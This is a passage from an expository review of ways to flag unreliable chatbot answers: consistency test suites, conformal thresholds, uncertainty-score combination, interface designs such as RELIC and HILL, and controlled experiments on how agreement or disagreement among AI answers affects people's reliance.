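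A Strong Warrant shows only that no test produced a reversal. Extra tests can lower a category but never raise it, so a suite with too few tests can only overstate support. A model that gives the same bad advice in every context would also get a Strong Warrant, just as a self-consistent error passes other checks. Vardi and Sedoc suggest that organisations first try a model on varied questions to see whether it gets high categories for everything.

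The validation covers choices between two options, and only part of the suite would apply to factual questions. Repetition and rewording would work for the tenant's question about her landlord, but changing the context would not. The correct notice period may well differ for emergency repairs or in another city, so a different answer in those cases would not indicate weak support.

Vardi and Sedoc did not test whether seeing a certificate changes what people do, and they leave that to later research. They point out that appropriate reliance is hard to measure in the settings where the certificate would be most useful, because nobody knows which recommendations are right.

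### Calls, delay and price

The suite takes many more calls than a plain answer. The model under test answers about 31 times: once for the reference recommendation, 10 times for the repeats, 4.2 times on average for the rewordings and 16 times for the changed contexts. Writing the tests takes about 20 more calls if each test needs one, for a total of roughly 50.

*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) provides figures for a rough price estimate. A typical call used 85 input and 66 output tokens, and at the prices given there for Llama 4 Maverick, an open model, 50 such calls cost about 0.4 cents. If the model under test instead costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, and a cheap model writes the tests, the suite costs about 7 cents. If the expensive model also writes 2,000 tokens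 of reasoning before each reply, the suite costs a little over $1.60, compared with 5 cents for the answer alone.

The delay depends mostly on how many calls can run at once. At one second per call, 50 calls in a row would take 50 seconds. The tests depend only on the question, so the software can start writing them while the model is answering. Haiku writes the eight tests for each changed context one after another in a single conversation, so the last test is ready after about eight seconds and the result arrives a second later. Requesting all eight tests in one reply would cut most of this wait. Comparing free-text replies also takes time, and Bouchard and Chauhan advise against entailment models where users need a fast response.

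The software could save some calls by stopping at the first failed tier, since that failure settles the category. Based on the counts in Vardi and Sedoc's study, this would cut the answering calls by about 27% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 19% for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, the tiers would have to run in sequence, and the user would not learn which contexts reverse the advice. Another option is to drop tier 3, which added little to the prediction of human consensus for any model, whereas tier 1 added the most. But few recommendations failed only at tier 3, so the evidence for dropping it is weak.

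Mouzouni stops repeating a question once the most common answer is far enough ahead of the next, and reports using about 10 samples on average instead of 20. But the published formula would require 20 identical replies before stopping, so the experiments apparently used a looser rule.

### Combining several results into one score

Vardi and Sedoc's rule does not let good results in one tier offset bad results in another. They also tried pooling all the reversals into one score, which gave correlations with human consensus of 0.20 to 0.54. A score that kept the order of the tiers but counted the reversals within them did slightly better, at 0.29 to 0.62. It did about as well as the four categories for most models and clearly better for Llama 3.1 8B, so counting reversals seems to recover information that the strict rule discards.

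A developer who has some graded answers can combine checks in more ways. In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) combined 19 measures of uncertainty, including agreement among samples, token probabilities and stated confidence. They used 100 graded answers to put the measures on a common scale and to fit any weights. The table shows how well each combination ranked wrong answers from GPT-4o mini, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

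| Rule | Trivia | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Best single measure | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Average of the raw scores | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Average after rescaling | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Fitted weights after rescaling | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Number of measures past a cut-off | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Decision tree | 0.47 | 0.43 |

A simple average is therefore hard to beat with so few graded answers, as long as the scores are on the same scale. The decision tree probably did badly because 100 examples are too few for such a flexible rule.

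Multiplying scores is stricter than averaging them. *End-to-End Chatbot Evaluation with Adaptive Reasoning and Uncertainty Filtering* (Dang, Le and Nguyen, 2026) describes a system that does have answer keys, which a model writes from the chatbot's own source documents. A second model grades the chatbot's answers in several steps and gives a confidence score for each step. The software multiplies these scores and sends the answer to a person if the product is too low. Three steps at 90% give 73%, and six give 53%, so longer reasoning gets a lower score even if every step is equally sound.

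### Setting the flag threshold from graded answers

To turn a score into a flag, someone has to choose a threshold. The direct method is to have people grade a sample of answers, then count the missed errors and false alarms at each possible threshold. Bouchard and Chauhan choose the threshold with the highest F1, but they note that the right choice also depends on how harmful missed errors are compared with false alarms. For example, if looking up an answer takes 5 minutes and acting on a wrong one wastes an hour, a lookup is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 5 in 60, or about 8%.

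A threshold chosen in this way may fit the sample better than it fits new questions. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) contrasts it with conformal methods, which add a margin for the size of the sample to provide a guarantee. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024) applied conformal methods to agreement between a model's own sampled answers. The model said "I don't know" when agreement was too low.

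*Pause and Reflect* (2026) uses a version called conformal risk control. For each threshold, the developer counts the graded answers that are both wrong and unflagged. The standard rule picks the threshold that flags the fewest answers while satisfying

(unflagged wrong answers + 1) ÷ (graded answers + 1) ≤ target

With 200 graded answers and a target of 5%, the threshold may leave at most nine wrong answers unflagged, since (9 + 1) ÷ (200 + 1) is just under 5%. With 50 graded answers, it may leave at most one.

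The guarantee limits the share of all answers that are both wrong and unflagged, on average over all questions. A user may care more about the share of unflagged answers that are wrong, which can be much higher. If the system flags 60 of every 100 answers and 4 of the other 40 are wrong, it meets the 5% target, but 10% of the unflagged answers are wrong.

Guaranteeing that second share takes more grading. In *Certified by Abstention*, Balaji (2026) calculates the minimum for a developer who compares 20 thresholds and accepts a 10% risk of missing the target, or 0.5% for each threshold. If 10% of the answers above a threshold were wrong, the chance of drawing 51 right ones in a row would be 0.9^51, or just under 0.5%. So a target of at most 10% wrong answers requires at least 51 graded answers above the threshold, all of them right, and a 5% target requires 104. If 5% of the answers above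 the threshold are wrong, the 10% target requires about 195 graded answers.

Small samples therefore often produce no usable threshold. Balaji tested seven small open models on school mathematics, with 67 to 158 graded problems each. When the target was three quarters of the model's normal error rate, the method found a threshold in at most 10% of trials for 15 of the 21 combinations of model and score. Under the guarantee, a trial with no threshold also counts as a success. In one simulated setting, the method found a threshold in 0.4% of trials, and 69% of those thresholds missed the target, usually by a small margin.

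Mouzouni's method requires less grading because it has an easier goal, which is to estimate one reliability level for a system across a whole task. A person marks the most common of ten replies to each of 50 to 100 questions as right or wrong. The reliability level is the number right divided by one more than the number of questions, so 47 right out of 50 gives 47 ÷ 51, or 92%. This figure helps an organisation decide whether to deploy the system, but it does not tell a user which answers to doubt.

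### When the model or the questions change

All these guarantees assume that new questions and answers resemble the graded ones. Bakman and colleagues tested what happens when they don't. They used 500 graded answers to set thresholds for every level of recall, then measured how far actual recall on trivia questions was from the intended level. The table shows the average gap for Llama 3 8B, in percentage points.

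| Score | Threshold set on trivia | Threshold set on Google queries | Threshold set on school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 3.5 | 6.5 | 7.3 |
| Average similarity of the samples | 4.1 | 3.3 | 16.9 |
| Agreement across paraphrased questions | 8.2 | 8.6 | 11.3 |
| Stated confidence | 17.2 | 18.2 | 28.0 |

A developer who set a similarity threshold on mathematics to catch 80% of errors might catch 63% on trivia, or 97% with many more false alarms. Semantic entropy was one of the few scores whose recall stayed fairly close to the target in every setting, for both Llama and GPT-4o mini.

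Moving to harder questions is particularly risky. When Balaji applied thresholds to a different set of questions, the error rate among accepted answers exceeded the target in 40 of 45 cases where the new questions were harder, and in none of the 27 where they were easier. Changing the model can have the same effect. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) set thresholds using claims written by GPT-4 and applied them to text from a small Qwen model. Accuracy could fall below the promised level, especially when that level was high. If a new model makes fewer errors, each flag is less likely to be correct, even if recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same.

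Some methods are designed to handle changes in the questions without new grading. Mouzouni suggests giving more weight to the graded questions that most resemble the new ones, which requires knowing how the mix of questions has shifted. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) converts agreement into a probability without any graded answers. When the language of the questions changed, these probabilities were off by an average of 8 percentage points, compared with 14 for token probabilities. However, this method also loses its formal guarantee under such a change.

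Another approach is to give a guarantee only when the data support one. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for an operator who wants to limit errors and still answer at least a set share of questions automatically. Without the second requirement, a system could meet its error target by flagging almost everything. The method uses graded answers to the old questions and ungraded examples of the new ones, and either finds a threshold that meets both requirements or reports that it cannot. It found no such threshold when the researchers moved from questions about Wikipedia articles to questions about news stories.

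## Ways of showing the results to users: products, prototypes and interviews

The results of a test suite help only if the user notices them and knows what to do next. Suppose the tenant's chatbot replies, "Your landlord must give you 48 hours' written notice before entering." When the software repeats her question, seven of the ten replies give 48 hours, two give 24 and one gives no fixed period, as before, but all ten include the requirement for written notice. The answer to the follow-up question about 30 hours again contradicts the 48-hour figure. The table shows six ways to present these results.

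| Display | What the tenant sees | What she learns | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score | "Agreement: 70%" | The answer is less certain than it sounds | Which detail is in doubt, and what the other replies were |
| List of tests | "Repetition: 7 of 10 agreed. Follow-up about 30 hours: failed." | Which checks the answer failed | Speed, since she has to work out what each test means |
| Conflicting answers | "48 hours (7 replies), 24 hours (2), no fixed period (1)" | What to look up | The failed follow-up |
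| Marks on doubtful claims | The answer, with "48 hours" underlined | Which detail to check | The alternatives, unless she can click to see them |
| Warning on failure only | "The system gave conflicting answers to this question." | That she should check | The reason, and any information about answers without a warning |
| Answer withheld | "No reliable answer found. Try your city's housing office." | Where else to ask | The answer, which may have been right |

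### What each display leaves out

A single score is quick to read, but the tenant may take 70% agreement to mean a 70% chance that the answer is right. She learns more from seeing the conflicting replies, but she may treat them as a vote and accept the most common answer, 48 hours, even if the model keeps making the same mistake.

Designers who mark doubtful claims have to decide how much text to mark. Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025) developed six designs in *Highlight All the Phrases*. Three mark single terms and three mark whole phrases. Each set has one design that colours all the text on a scale from red to green, one that colours only the parts that score below 0.5, and one that adds a number to every part. The researchers left out scores for the whole response because earlier research had found that users disliked them and could not use them to locate errors.

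Do and colleagues set their scores by hand from a source text, but the same designs could display the results of consistency checks. In the tenant's answer, a term-level mark would colour only "48". A phrase-level mark might colour "48 hours' written notice", which would also cast doubt on whether notice must be in writing, even though every reply supported that requirement. If the software colours only the doubtful parts, the tenant may assume that it has verified the rest.

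Withholding a flagged answer is the only option that stops a user from acting on a wrong figure, but it blocks many right answers when most flags are false alarms. If a chatbot is wrong 2% of the time, and a test suite flags 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, withholding the flagged answers would block 12 wrong answers and 98 right ones in every 1,000. If those answers were shown with a warning instead, users could still look up and use the 98 right ones. Either way, the other 8 wrong answers would appear without a warning, and some users might trust them more for that reason.

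A display can also combine several forms. For example, the tenant could see a short warning and click on it to read the conflicting replies.

### When people check answers at all

People who see no reason to check a model's answer won't open a report on it. Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people online, nearly all of them in Germany or Switzerland. Of those who used language models, 38% said they always verified the output, 51% said they did so selectively, and 11% said they never did.

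These figures probably overstate how much people check. Ryser and colleagues recruited through their university, LinkedIn and email, and relied on self-reports. Some respondents who claimed to verify everything also admitted accepting the model's summaries without question. In the EY survey they cite, only 27% of users in Germany verified AI-generated content.

In their written answers, a quarter of the respondents said that how carefully they checked the model's output depended on the possible consequences. For example, they might check it carefully for a university essay but not at all for a casual question. One respondent was more likely to check when an error would matter more, when they knew less about the subject and when the answer seemed less logical. Others checked only if something looked strange or unclear.

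That last habit fails with plausible errors because they don't look strange. A flag could prompt a check that the person would otherwise skip, but it would have to appear automatically.

A fifth of respondents also suggested that the model cite its sources consistently, and several suggested a confidence score. Another 16% wanted clear warnings that the model could be wrong. Such a general warning appears beside both right and wrong answers, so it cannot help users tell them apart.

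### What people ask for and what they misread

*From ChatGPT to FactGPT* (Leiser, Eckhardt and colleagues, 2023) describes workshops in which everyday users designed features to help them identify hallucinations. Machine-learning experts who then assessed the features' feasibility liked many of them but thought they would be difficult to build. According to Do and colleagues, the workshop participants wanted a percentage or a rating of high, medium or low, with visual aids such as coloured underlines to separate fact from fiction.

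The next study, *HILL* (Leiser, Knaeble and colleagues, 2024), tested how well people understood such features. It put 17 of the workshop features into three clickable mock-ups of ChatGPT, each with a prepared question and answer. Nine people aged 22 to 59 tried all three while thinking aloud, then named the features that had helped them most.

| Feature | Named as a top feature, out of 9 people | Problems |
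|---|---|---|
| List of source links behind a button | 6 | Two people overlooked the button |
| Slider for the minimum confidence | 5 | Three people saw it as more of a toy |
| High, medium or low rating in colour | 3 | People did not know how the system had calculated it |
| Percentage score | 2 | The same problem |
| Red underlining of uncertain passages | 2 | Three people were confused, and some took it for a link or a typing error |
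| Hedged wording, such as "I'm not entirely sure" | 1 | Two people overlooked it |
| Disclaimer at the start | 0 | Seven people saw no use for it |

Small design choices made a large difference. Nobody chose the high, medium or low rating as a top feature when it appeared without colour, although it gave the same information as the coloured version. One participant guessed that the score combined the number of sources, their quality and the number of uncertain passages, which would be wrong for a score based on repeated answers. A label such as "7 of 10 replies agreed" would at least make the calculation clear.

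A mark on one passage can also affect how much people trust the rest. One mock-up highlighted paragraphs that might reflect a commercial interest, and five participants lost confidence in the whole response. In the same way, a tenant who sees a mark on "48 hours" might stop believing that the notice has to be in writing.

Leiser and colleagues then built a working tool, also named HILL, on GPT-3.5. The tool relies mainly on the model's assessment of its own answer, not on repeated answers. It prompts the model for sources, possible errors, political leaning, commercial interest and a rating of the answer's accuracy. It combines the results into one confidence score, half of which comes from the accuracy rating.

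The formula shows how a combined score can hide a specific problem. The number of errors found determines 30% of the score, and this part falls from full marks for no errors to zero for four, so finding one false statement takes only 7.5 points off a score out of 100. The tool also highlights the statement in the text, which is much harder to miss than a drop from 90 to 82.5.

In an online survey, 17 people compared HILL with the ordinary ChatGPT interface on a seven-point scale. They rated HILL 6.71 and ChatGPT 3.65 for drawing attention to possible hallucinations. However, they viewed factual statements less critically with HILL (3.76) than with ChatGPT (5.12). Leiser and colleagues recognise that this could increase over-reliance when the tool misses an error. They also warn that participants may have given favourable answers to please the researchers. The two ratings suggest that people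 can become less careful because they believe a tool is good at finding errors.

### RELIC: inspecting claims across several replies

Cheng, Sachan and colleagues (2023) designed *RELIC*, an interface for comparing repeated answers. They began by watching five people use an ordinary tool to answer factual questions with GPT-3. The participants knew the model could be wrong, and the researchers encouraged them to generate several versions of each text. Nobody generated more than five per question, and comparing even these was tiring because the participants had to remember what each version said.

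One participant was inclined to trust the model if the first three versions agreed, and would read only three even if given ten. Three versions are too few to expose an error that the model makes on most runs.

RELIC compares the responses for the user. Like Farquhar and colleagues' method for long answers, it turns each claim in a response into a question, such as "What is Rodrigo's nationality?" But it looks for the answers in the other full responses instead of generating new answers.

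RELIC shows the results as a small bar above each keyword in the response. The blue part is the share of other responses that support the keyword, the orange part is the share that contradict it, and the empty part is the share that lack the information. Clicking the bar lists the alternatives and how many responses gave each, and a side panel shows the sentences they came from. Users can also select a passage for RELIC to check, or edit the text and see new bars. A separate panel lists all the claims.

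Ten people aged 25 to 54 used RELIC to check and correct a biography of the designer Don Featherstone. They all considered the number of supporting responses the most important clue, but they disagreed about how to treat claims that most responses didn't mention. Some deleted these claims. One participant kept minor details as long as no response contradicted them, and another would check every unsupported claim only for a serious report. A display that combines "contradicted" and "not mentioned" into one score would hide a difference that these people cared about.

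Participants also used their own reasoning. One accepted 1936 as Featherstone's year of birth because it made his age fit the dates of his career. Others made doubtful claims vaguer. Two people shortened the birthplace in the response from "Leominster, Massachusetts" to "Massachusetts" because all the alternatives were towns in that state. This was a good decision, since Featherstone was born in Worcester. Only one of the other responses had given Worcester, so going with the majority would have kept the error.

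Making a claim vaguer does not make it true if the model invented the event. One participant changed the year in which Featherstone supposedly entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame from 2007 to "2000s", because all the alternative dates were after 2000.

The editing function carries a similar risk. One participant said, "I felt comfortable when seeing all orange bars turn into blue." But a user can turn the bars blue by rewriting the text to match claims that most of the responses share, whether or not those claims are true. Three participants wanted RELIC to use evidence from outside the model's own responses, and one of them had seen models make errors confidently.

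Some parts of the interface were confusing or rarely used. Four people selected the wrong passage when they tried to ask a question. For example, one wanted to know when Featherstone created the flamingo but selected the words describing the event instead of the year, so RELIC generated a question about something else. Four people rarely used the list of claims, and one of them said the marked text took almost all their attention.

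Participants rated RELIC an average of 5.7 on a seven-point scale for ease of use, but only 4.6 for their confidence in using it. All of them said they would never deliberately repeat a question to an ordinary chatbot and compare the replies, so RELIC got them to look at evidence they would normally have missed. The study had no comparison group. Cheng and colleagues examined participants' strategies and opinions but did not report how many errors participants corrected or how many true statements they removed, and left the effect on decisions to later research.

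### Test suites that programmers seldom read

The task of RELIC's participants was to check a text. People with other work to do may pay less attention to test results, even if they can understand them. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) reports this with an AI programming assistant. Aporia asks yes-or-no questions about how a program should behave and lists the programmer's decisions. It also writes a test suite for each decision, to check that the finished code follows it. These suites test code instead of comparing answers, but they raise the same problem of how to show the results.

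Fourteen people, including students and professional software engineers, spent 25 minutes on one task with Aporia and 25 minutes on another with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. Eleven said they did not always engage with the test suites from either assistant. Aporia puts a short plain-language summary before each test, but participants often overlooked the summaries too. One participant found the tests too wordy and could not easily tell whether they were correct. The same concern applies to consistency checks, which can also be faulty.

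The tests still helped five participants decide which parts of the program to try out by hand. Similarly, a failed test labelled "Is 30 hours' notice enough?" would show the tenant what to look up, even if she never reads how the test works.

Participants much preferred the list of decisions to the test suites, rating their usefulness 4.4 and 3.3 out of 5. They could skim the list and went back to it as they worked. When they later described how their code behaved, 4.7% of their statements about code made with Aporia conflicted with that code, compared with 12.1% for code made with Claude Code. The study does not separate the effect of the list from that of the questions, which also made people think about their design. Kasibatla and colleagues concluded that developers working quickly will ignore a display unless they can skim it.

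### Products that let users compare models

Commercial products more often help users check an answer against outside material. For example, Perplexity and Google link to sources, and the research tool Elicit shows retrieved passages (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026). A few products also let users compare the answers of different models.

Microsoft's blog post *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026) announced two such features in March 2026 for Researcher, an agent that writes long reports from the web and a user's work files. In one of them, Council, an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model each write a full report on the same question. A third model then summarises where the reports agree, where they differ and what each one adds. The user can read the summary and both reports side by side.

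The other feature, Critique, has a second model review and improve the first model's draft before the user sees it. Researcher uses Critique by default, when the model setting is on automatic, so users see the disagreements between models only if they select Council. According to Microsoft's help page, Council also requires a Copilot licence and membership of Frontier, a programme for trying features before general release.

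Perplexity offers a similar feature called Model Council. According to the technology news site CIOL, several models respond to the same query at once in a single interface, so users don't have to switch between models and compare the answers themselves.

Council's summary solves part of the problem that RELIC's first participants had, because users don't have to remember two long reports. But the model that writes the summary can miss a disagreement or report one that isn't there. The two reports may also agree only because both models made the same mistake.

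Microsoft's evidence of better results is for Critique. On DRACO, a set of 100 complex research tasks, Critique scored 2.58 points higher for factual accuracy than Researcher with a single model, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the grader. The announcement and help page give no figures on how many people use Council, how often they read both reports, or whether they reject more wrong claims after seeing the models disagree.

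Small studies like those of HILL and RELIC could quickly show what Council's users need and what they misunderstand. If a quarter of users would misread a label, a study of nine people has a 92% chance of including at least one of them. To find out whether the comparison improves reliance, Microsoft would have to give two groups reports with known errors, show the comparison to only one group, and count how many right and wrong claims each group accepts.

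## Controlled experiments in which people see answers agree or disagree

A limited search of research papers from 2025 and 2026 found no controlled experiment in which users saw the results of an automatic test suite. The closest use of repeated answers is in *Adjust for Trust* (2025). In one of its experiments, software sampled a language model's answer to each question several times, recommended the most common answer and treated its share of the samples as the model's confidence. But the experiment compared an assistant that adapted its explanations to each user's level of trust with one that did not, so it didn't test how seeing the agreement affects users.

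Other experiments tested parts of such a display. Participants saw conflicting passages from one chatbot, an explanation that contradicted itself, a second adviser's opinion, a panel's votes, or separate assessments by one model. They had to work out for themselves what a conflict meant, whereas a test suite would report that a check had failed.

### Conflicting passages from one chatbot

Lee, Son and colleagues (2024), in *One vs. Many*, began by studying how a chatbot's replies differ. They put 20 questions to ChatGPT, then repeated each question, reworded it or asked whether the answer was correct. They sorted the differences between the 60 resulting pairs of replies into five types:

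- The main answers differ, and so do all the supporting details.
- The main answer is the same, but one reply has more supporting details.
- The main answer and the number of details are the same, but the details differ.
- Both replies have the same details, but one expands on them.
- Only the wording differs.

The last type was the most common, and the experiment used it together with the first. The 252 participants answered which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, then read one, two or three passages from a fictional AI assistant. Correct passages named the United Kingdom and wrong ones named Germany. Participants then answered the same question again as the first of three comprehension questions, and rated the AI's ability.

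People who read conflicting passages rated the AI as less capable. One wrote, "You can't trust it to give you a real answer." The effect on comprehension is less certain. Average scores were similar whether or not the passages conflicted, and Lee and colleagues found a benefit from conflict only after adjusting for the share of correct passages and other factors. Conflict is hard to separate from that share, because any set that mixes right and wrong passages is inconsistent by definition. The benefit was also limited to people who read two passages. Among those who read three, conflict had no significant effect on comprehension, and some went with the majority.

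The experiment also recorded whether people switched from their first answer to the one that most of the passages gave. The table pools the published counts for participants whose first answer differed from the majority answer.

| Passages | Started wrong, majority right | Started right, majority wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One passage, or several that agreed | 36 of 38 switched (95%) | 18 of 19 switched (95%) |
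| Three passages, split two to one | 27 of 38 switched (71%) | 11 of 16 switched (69%) |

A single dissenting passage made people more likely to keep their own answer, by about the same amount whether that answer was right or wrong. RAIR fell from 95% to 71%, and RSR rose from 5% to 31%. People did not get better at telling when the AI was right. They had little chance to, because equal numbers of participants saw mostly right and mostly wrong sets of passages, so a dissenting passage gave no information about whether the majority was right. The counts are also small and come from a single question.

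This set-up resembles a display of raw reruns, without the counts or summary that software could add.

### Contradictions within one answer

An answer can also conflict with itself. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong 13 times, and participants ended up agreeing with it in nine of those cases. Some became more confident when ChatGPT gave the same answer several times. Those who noticed a contradiction often investigated it. One participant saw ChatGPT date Tesla's first car to 2008 and then to 2006, asked three more rounds of questions and reached the right answer.

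In the main experiment, 308 people each answered eight hard factual questions with the help of a fictional assistant called Theta, which was right half the time. Explanations made people more likely to follow Theta whether it was right or wrong. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. In one, Theta said that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million, which makes the share about half.

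Participants agreed with wrong answers 83.3% of the time when the explanation was consistent, 69.7% when it contradicted itself, and about 73% when there was no explanation. A contradiction therefore roughly cancelled the persuasive effect of an explanation, but participants still accepted most of the wrong answers.

Kim and colleagues' comparison has two weaknesses. The contradictions arose naturally on three questions rather than being assigned at random, and those questions may have differed from the rest in other ways. Also, none of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment could not measure whether people would also reject a right answer whose explanation contained one. A test suite that raises false alarms would put users in that position.

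It is also unclear how reliable the effect is. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) describes another study, in which the consistency of an assistant called Theta affected secondary measures of reliance, such as confidence, but not how often participants were right.

Links to sources did better in Kim and colleagues' experiment. When Theta gave a bare answer, adding links raised people's agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 73.4% and lowered their agreement with wrong ones from 78.2% to 68.2%. The links led to mostly accurate outside evidence, whereas a contradiction gives readers a reason to doubt an answer without a way to find out whether it is right.

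### A second opinion beside the first

Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, ran three experiments in which people judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. Everyone received advice from an AI that was right on 15 of the 20 reviews. In the first experiment, with 428 people, some participants also saw another person's judgement of each review. These second opinions came from people who had agreed with the AI 77% of the time, half the time, or 30% of the time.

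All three kinds of second opinion reduced over-reliance and increased under-reliance, but accuracy did not change significantly. The regression results suggest that a typical participant judging a typical review with no second opinion would accept the AI's advice about 87% of the time when it was right and 79% of the time when it was wrong. If the second opinion came from someone who usually agreed with the AI but disagreed on this review, those figures would fall by similar amounts (20 and 24 points), to about 67% and 55%. When the second opinion agreed with the AI, participants were no more likely to follow the advice than with no second opinion.

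Part of the reason is that much of the disagreement was with correct advice. The people who seldom agreed with the AI disagreed with it on about 14 of the 20 reviews, but the AI was wrong on only five, so at least nine of those disagreements were mistaken.

The second experiment, with 516 people, used the same judgements but told some participants that the judgements came from another AI model. This label made little difference overall. The group whose "second AI" usually agreed with the first is the closest match to a check between two models. Compared with people who saw no second opinion, this group rejected correct advice more often, did not accept wrong advice significantly less often, and was less accurate.

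In the third experiment, which had 336 participants, the second-opinion groups saw a second opinion only if they clicked to request it. The overall results were much the same as before. Lu and colleagues then compared people who had asked at least once with matched people in the control group. When the second opinions usually agreed with the AI, those who asked accepted wrong advice less often without rejecting right advice more often. This is encouraging for a report that opens on request, but people who choose to ask may be more careful anyway, and matching cannot fully remove such differences.

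Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023), in *Dissenting Explanations*, had 178 people judge whether 20 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. One group saw a model's verdict with the words that supported it highlighted. Another group also saw a second model's opposite verdict, with its own supporting words highlighted. The second group followed the first model's wrong verdicts significantly less often, but the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly.

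People who saw the opposing verdict seem to have relied on their own judgement, since they agreed with the first model about as often as people who had worked without any AI. This did little to lower their accuracy because the first model was right on only 12 of the 20 reviews, or 60%, and people working alone were right 61% of the time. With a model that was right 95% of the time, the same reaction would lower accuracy considerably.

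A third group saw one model's verdict with the words for and against it highlighted. They accepted more wrong verdicts than people who saw a second model disagree. Mishra and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that adding each model's highlighted words to a simple disagreement signal can increase over-reliance. But no group saw the signal without the words, so the experiment can't separate their effects. It also didn't test whether naming the models matters.

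### Panels of several AI advisers

With more than two advisers, people can see how the votes are split. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) had participants make 50 predictions of one kind: whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed-dater would want to meet a partner again. They made an initial prediction, saw advice from one, three or five AI advisers, and then made a final prediction. The advisers were simple statistical models, each right 70% of the time, with explanations written by GPT-4o.

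Of the 348 people in the study, 260 took part in this comparison. People made better final predictions with three advisers than with one for income (73.7% correct against 70.6%) and dating (medians of 68% against 64%), but the difference for reoffending was not significant. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

The table shows how people responded to three advisers when their own first prediction differed from the majority's.

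| Task | Switched to right advice: unanimous | Switched to right advice: two to one | Kept a right answer against wrong advice: unanimous | Kept a right answer against wrong advice: two to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

People followed a unanimous panel more readily, whether it was right or wrong. The figures for unanimous wrong advice come from few cases per person and vary widely between people. Confidence also rose after unanimous advice and fell after split advice.

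Unanimous panels were right more often than split ones, so a split was informative here, unlike the dissenting passage about Nobel laureates. It was therefore reasonable on average for people to follow unanimous panels more readily, even though this made those panels' rare errors harder to resist. With five advisers, advice improved people's predictions on all three tasks when the vote was four to one, but on none of them when it was three to two. Tsuchiya and Baba suggest that an almost even split left people confused. They also gave some panels faces, names and a conversational tone, which made no significant difference to accuracy or reliance.

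The panels gave users several votes and left them to weigh the result, much as a count of agreeing reruns would. However, the researchers did not randomly assign which cases produced agreement. Cases on which the models agree may also be easier for people, so comparing unanimous with split advice does not isolate the effect of seeing the vote.

### Agreement as a persuasive cue

Mishra and colleagues' used-car experiment deals with this problem and comes closest to a consistency check within one system. They called GPT-5.1 three times for each car, once with the photographs, once with the specifications and once with both. The third call produced the overall advice on whether the asking price was reasonable or too high. Three car experts had decided the correct answers. Each participant judged 16 cars and saw the overall advice for each one. Half the participants also saw the model's separate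 conclusions from the photographs and from the specifications.

Mishra and colleagues chose the cars so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two separate assessments agreed, so agreement was not evidence that the advice was right. The next table shows how agreement affected people, with accuracy calculated from the acceptance rates.

| Separate assessments | Shown to participants? | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice | Gap | Accuracy |
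|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | No | 70.8% | 62.5% | 8.3 points | 62.5% |
| Agreed | Yes | 80.0% | 75.0% | 5.0 points | 66.3% |
| Disagreed | No | 68.8% | 53.8% | 15.0 points | 63.2% |
| Disagreed | Yes | 69.4% | 53.3% | 16.1 points | 63.7% |

Seeing the assessments agree made people accept more of the AI's advice, both right and wrong. They rejected 25.0% of the wrong advice, down from 37.5%. Their accuracy still rose by nearly four points because the AI was usually right, but the gap between their acceptance rates for right and wrong advice shrank. Seeing the assessments disagree had almost no effect.

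The difference between the two effects on acceptance was statistically clear. Showing the assessments raised overall accuracy by 2.2 points, but this gain was not statistically clear and was below the 3.7 points that the experiment could reliably detect. The figures for wrong advice are less certain than those for right advice because they rest on only eight cars with agreeing assessments and eight with disagreeing ones.

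Participants rejected wrong advice more often on the cars where the assessments disagreed, even when they could not see the disagreement. Those cars may have looked more doubtful. Participants who knew more about cars also rejected more wrong advice.

Mishra and colleagues suggest several reasons why the visible disagreement had no effect. Nothing on the screen explained what the disagreement meant. The price tended to be rated reasonable in the assessment from the photographs, so participants may not have thought a conflict with the specifications was important. Where the AI gave explanations, each covered only one assessment, and none explained why the two differed. Some participants may not have looked at the separate assessments, and the experiment did not record whether they did.

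Mishra and colleagues also suggest that agreement may have had this effect because people treated the two assessments as independent sources. Both came from the same model, whose errors can be related. They cite a 2019 psychology experiment by Yousif, Aboody and Keil, in which people were swayed by agreement between sources that were not independent, even after learning that it should carry no extra weight. If chatbot users do the same, they may read "10 of 10 agreed" as ten separate confirmations even if they are told that all ten replies came from one model.

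### Why the results clash

In Lu and colleagues' experiments, disagreement reduced reliance but agreement did not increase it. Mishra and colleagues found the reverse. The table compares all six experiments on where the conflict was, whether it predicted error, and how people responded.

| Study | Where the conflict lay | Did disagreement predict error? | Response to disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
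| Lee and colleagues | Between passages from one AI | No, by design | Followed right and wrong majorities less |
| Kim and colleagues | Within one answer | Yes, it occurred only with wrong answers | Accepted fewer wrong answers |
| Lu and colleagues | Between an AI and a second adviser | Weakly at best, if the adviser seldom agreed with the AI | Accepted less right and wrong advice |
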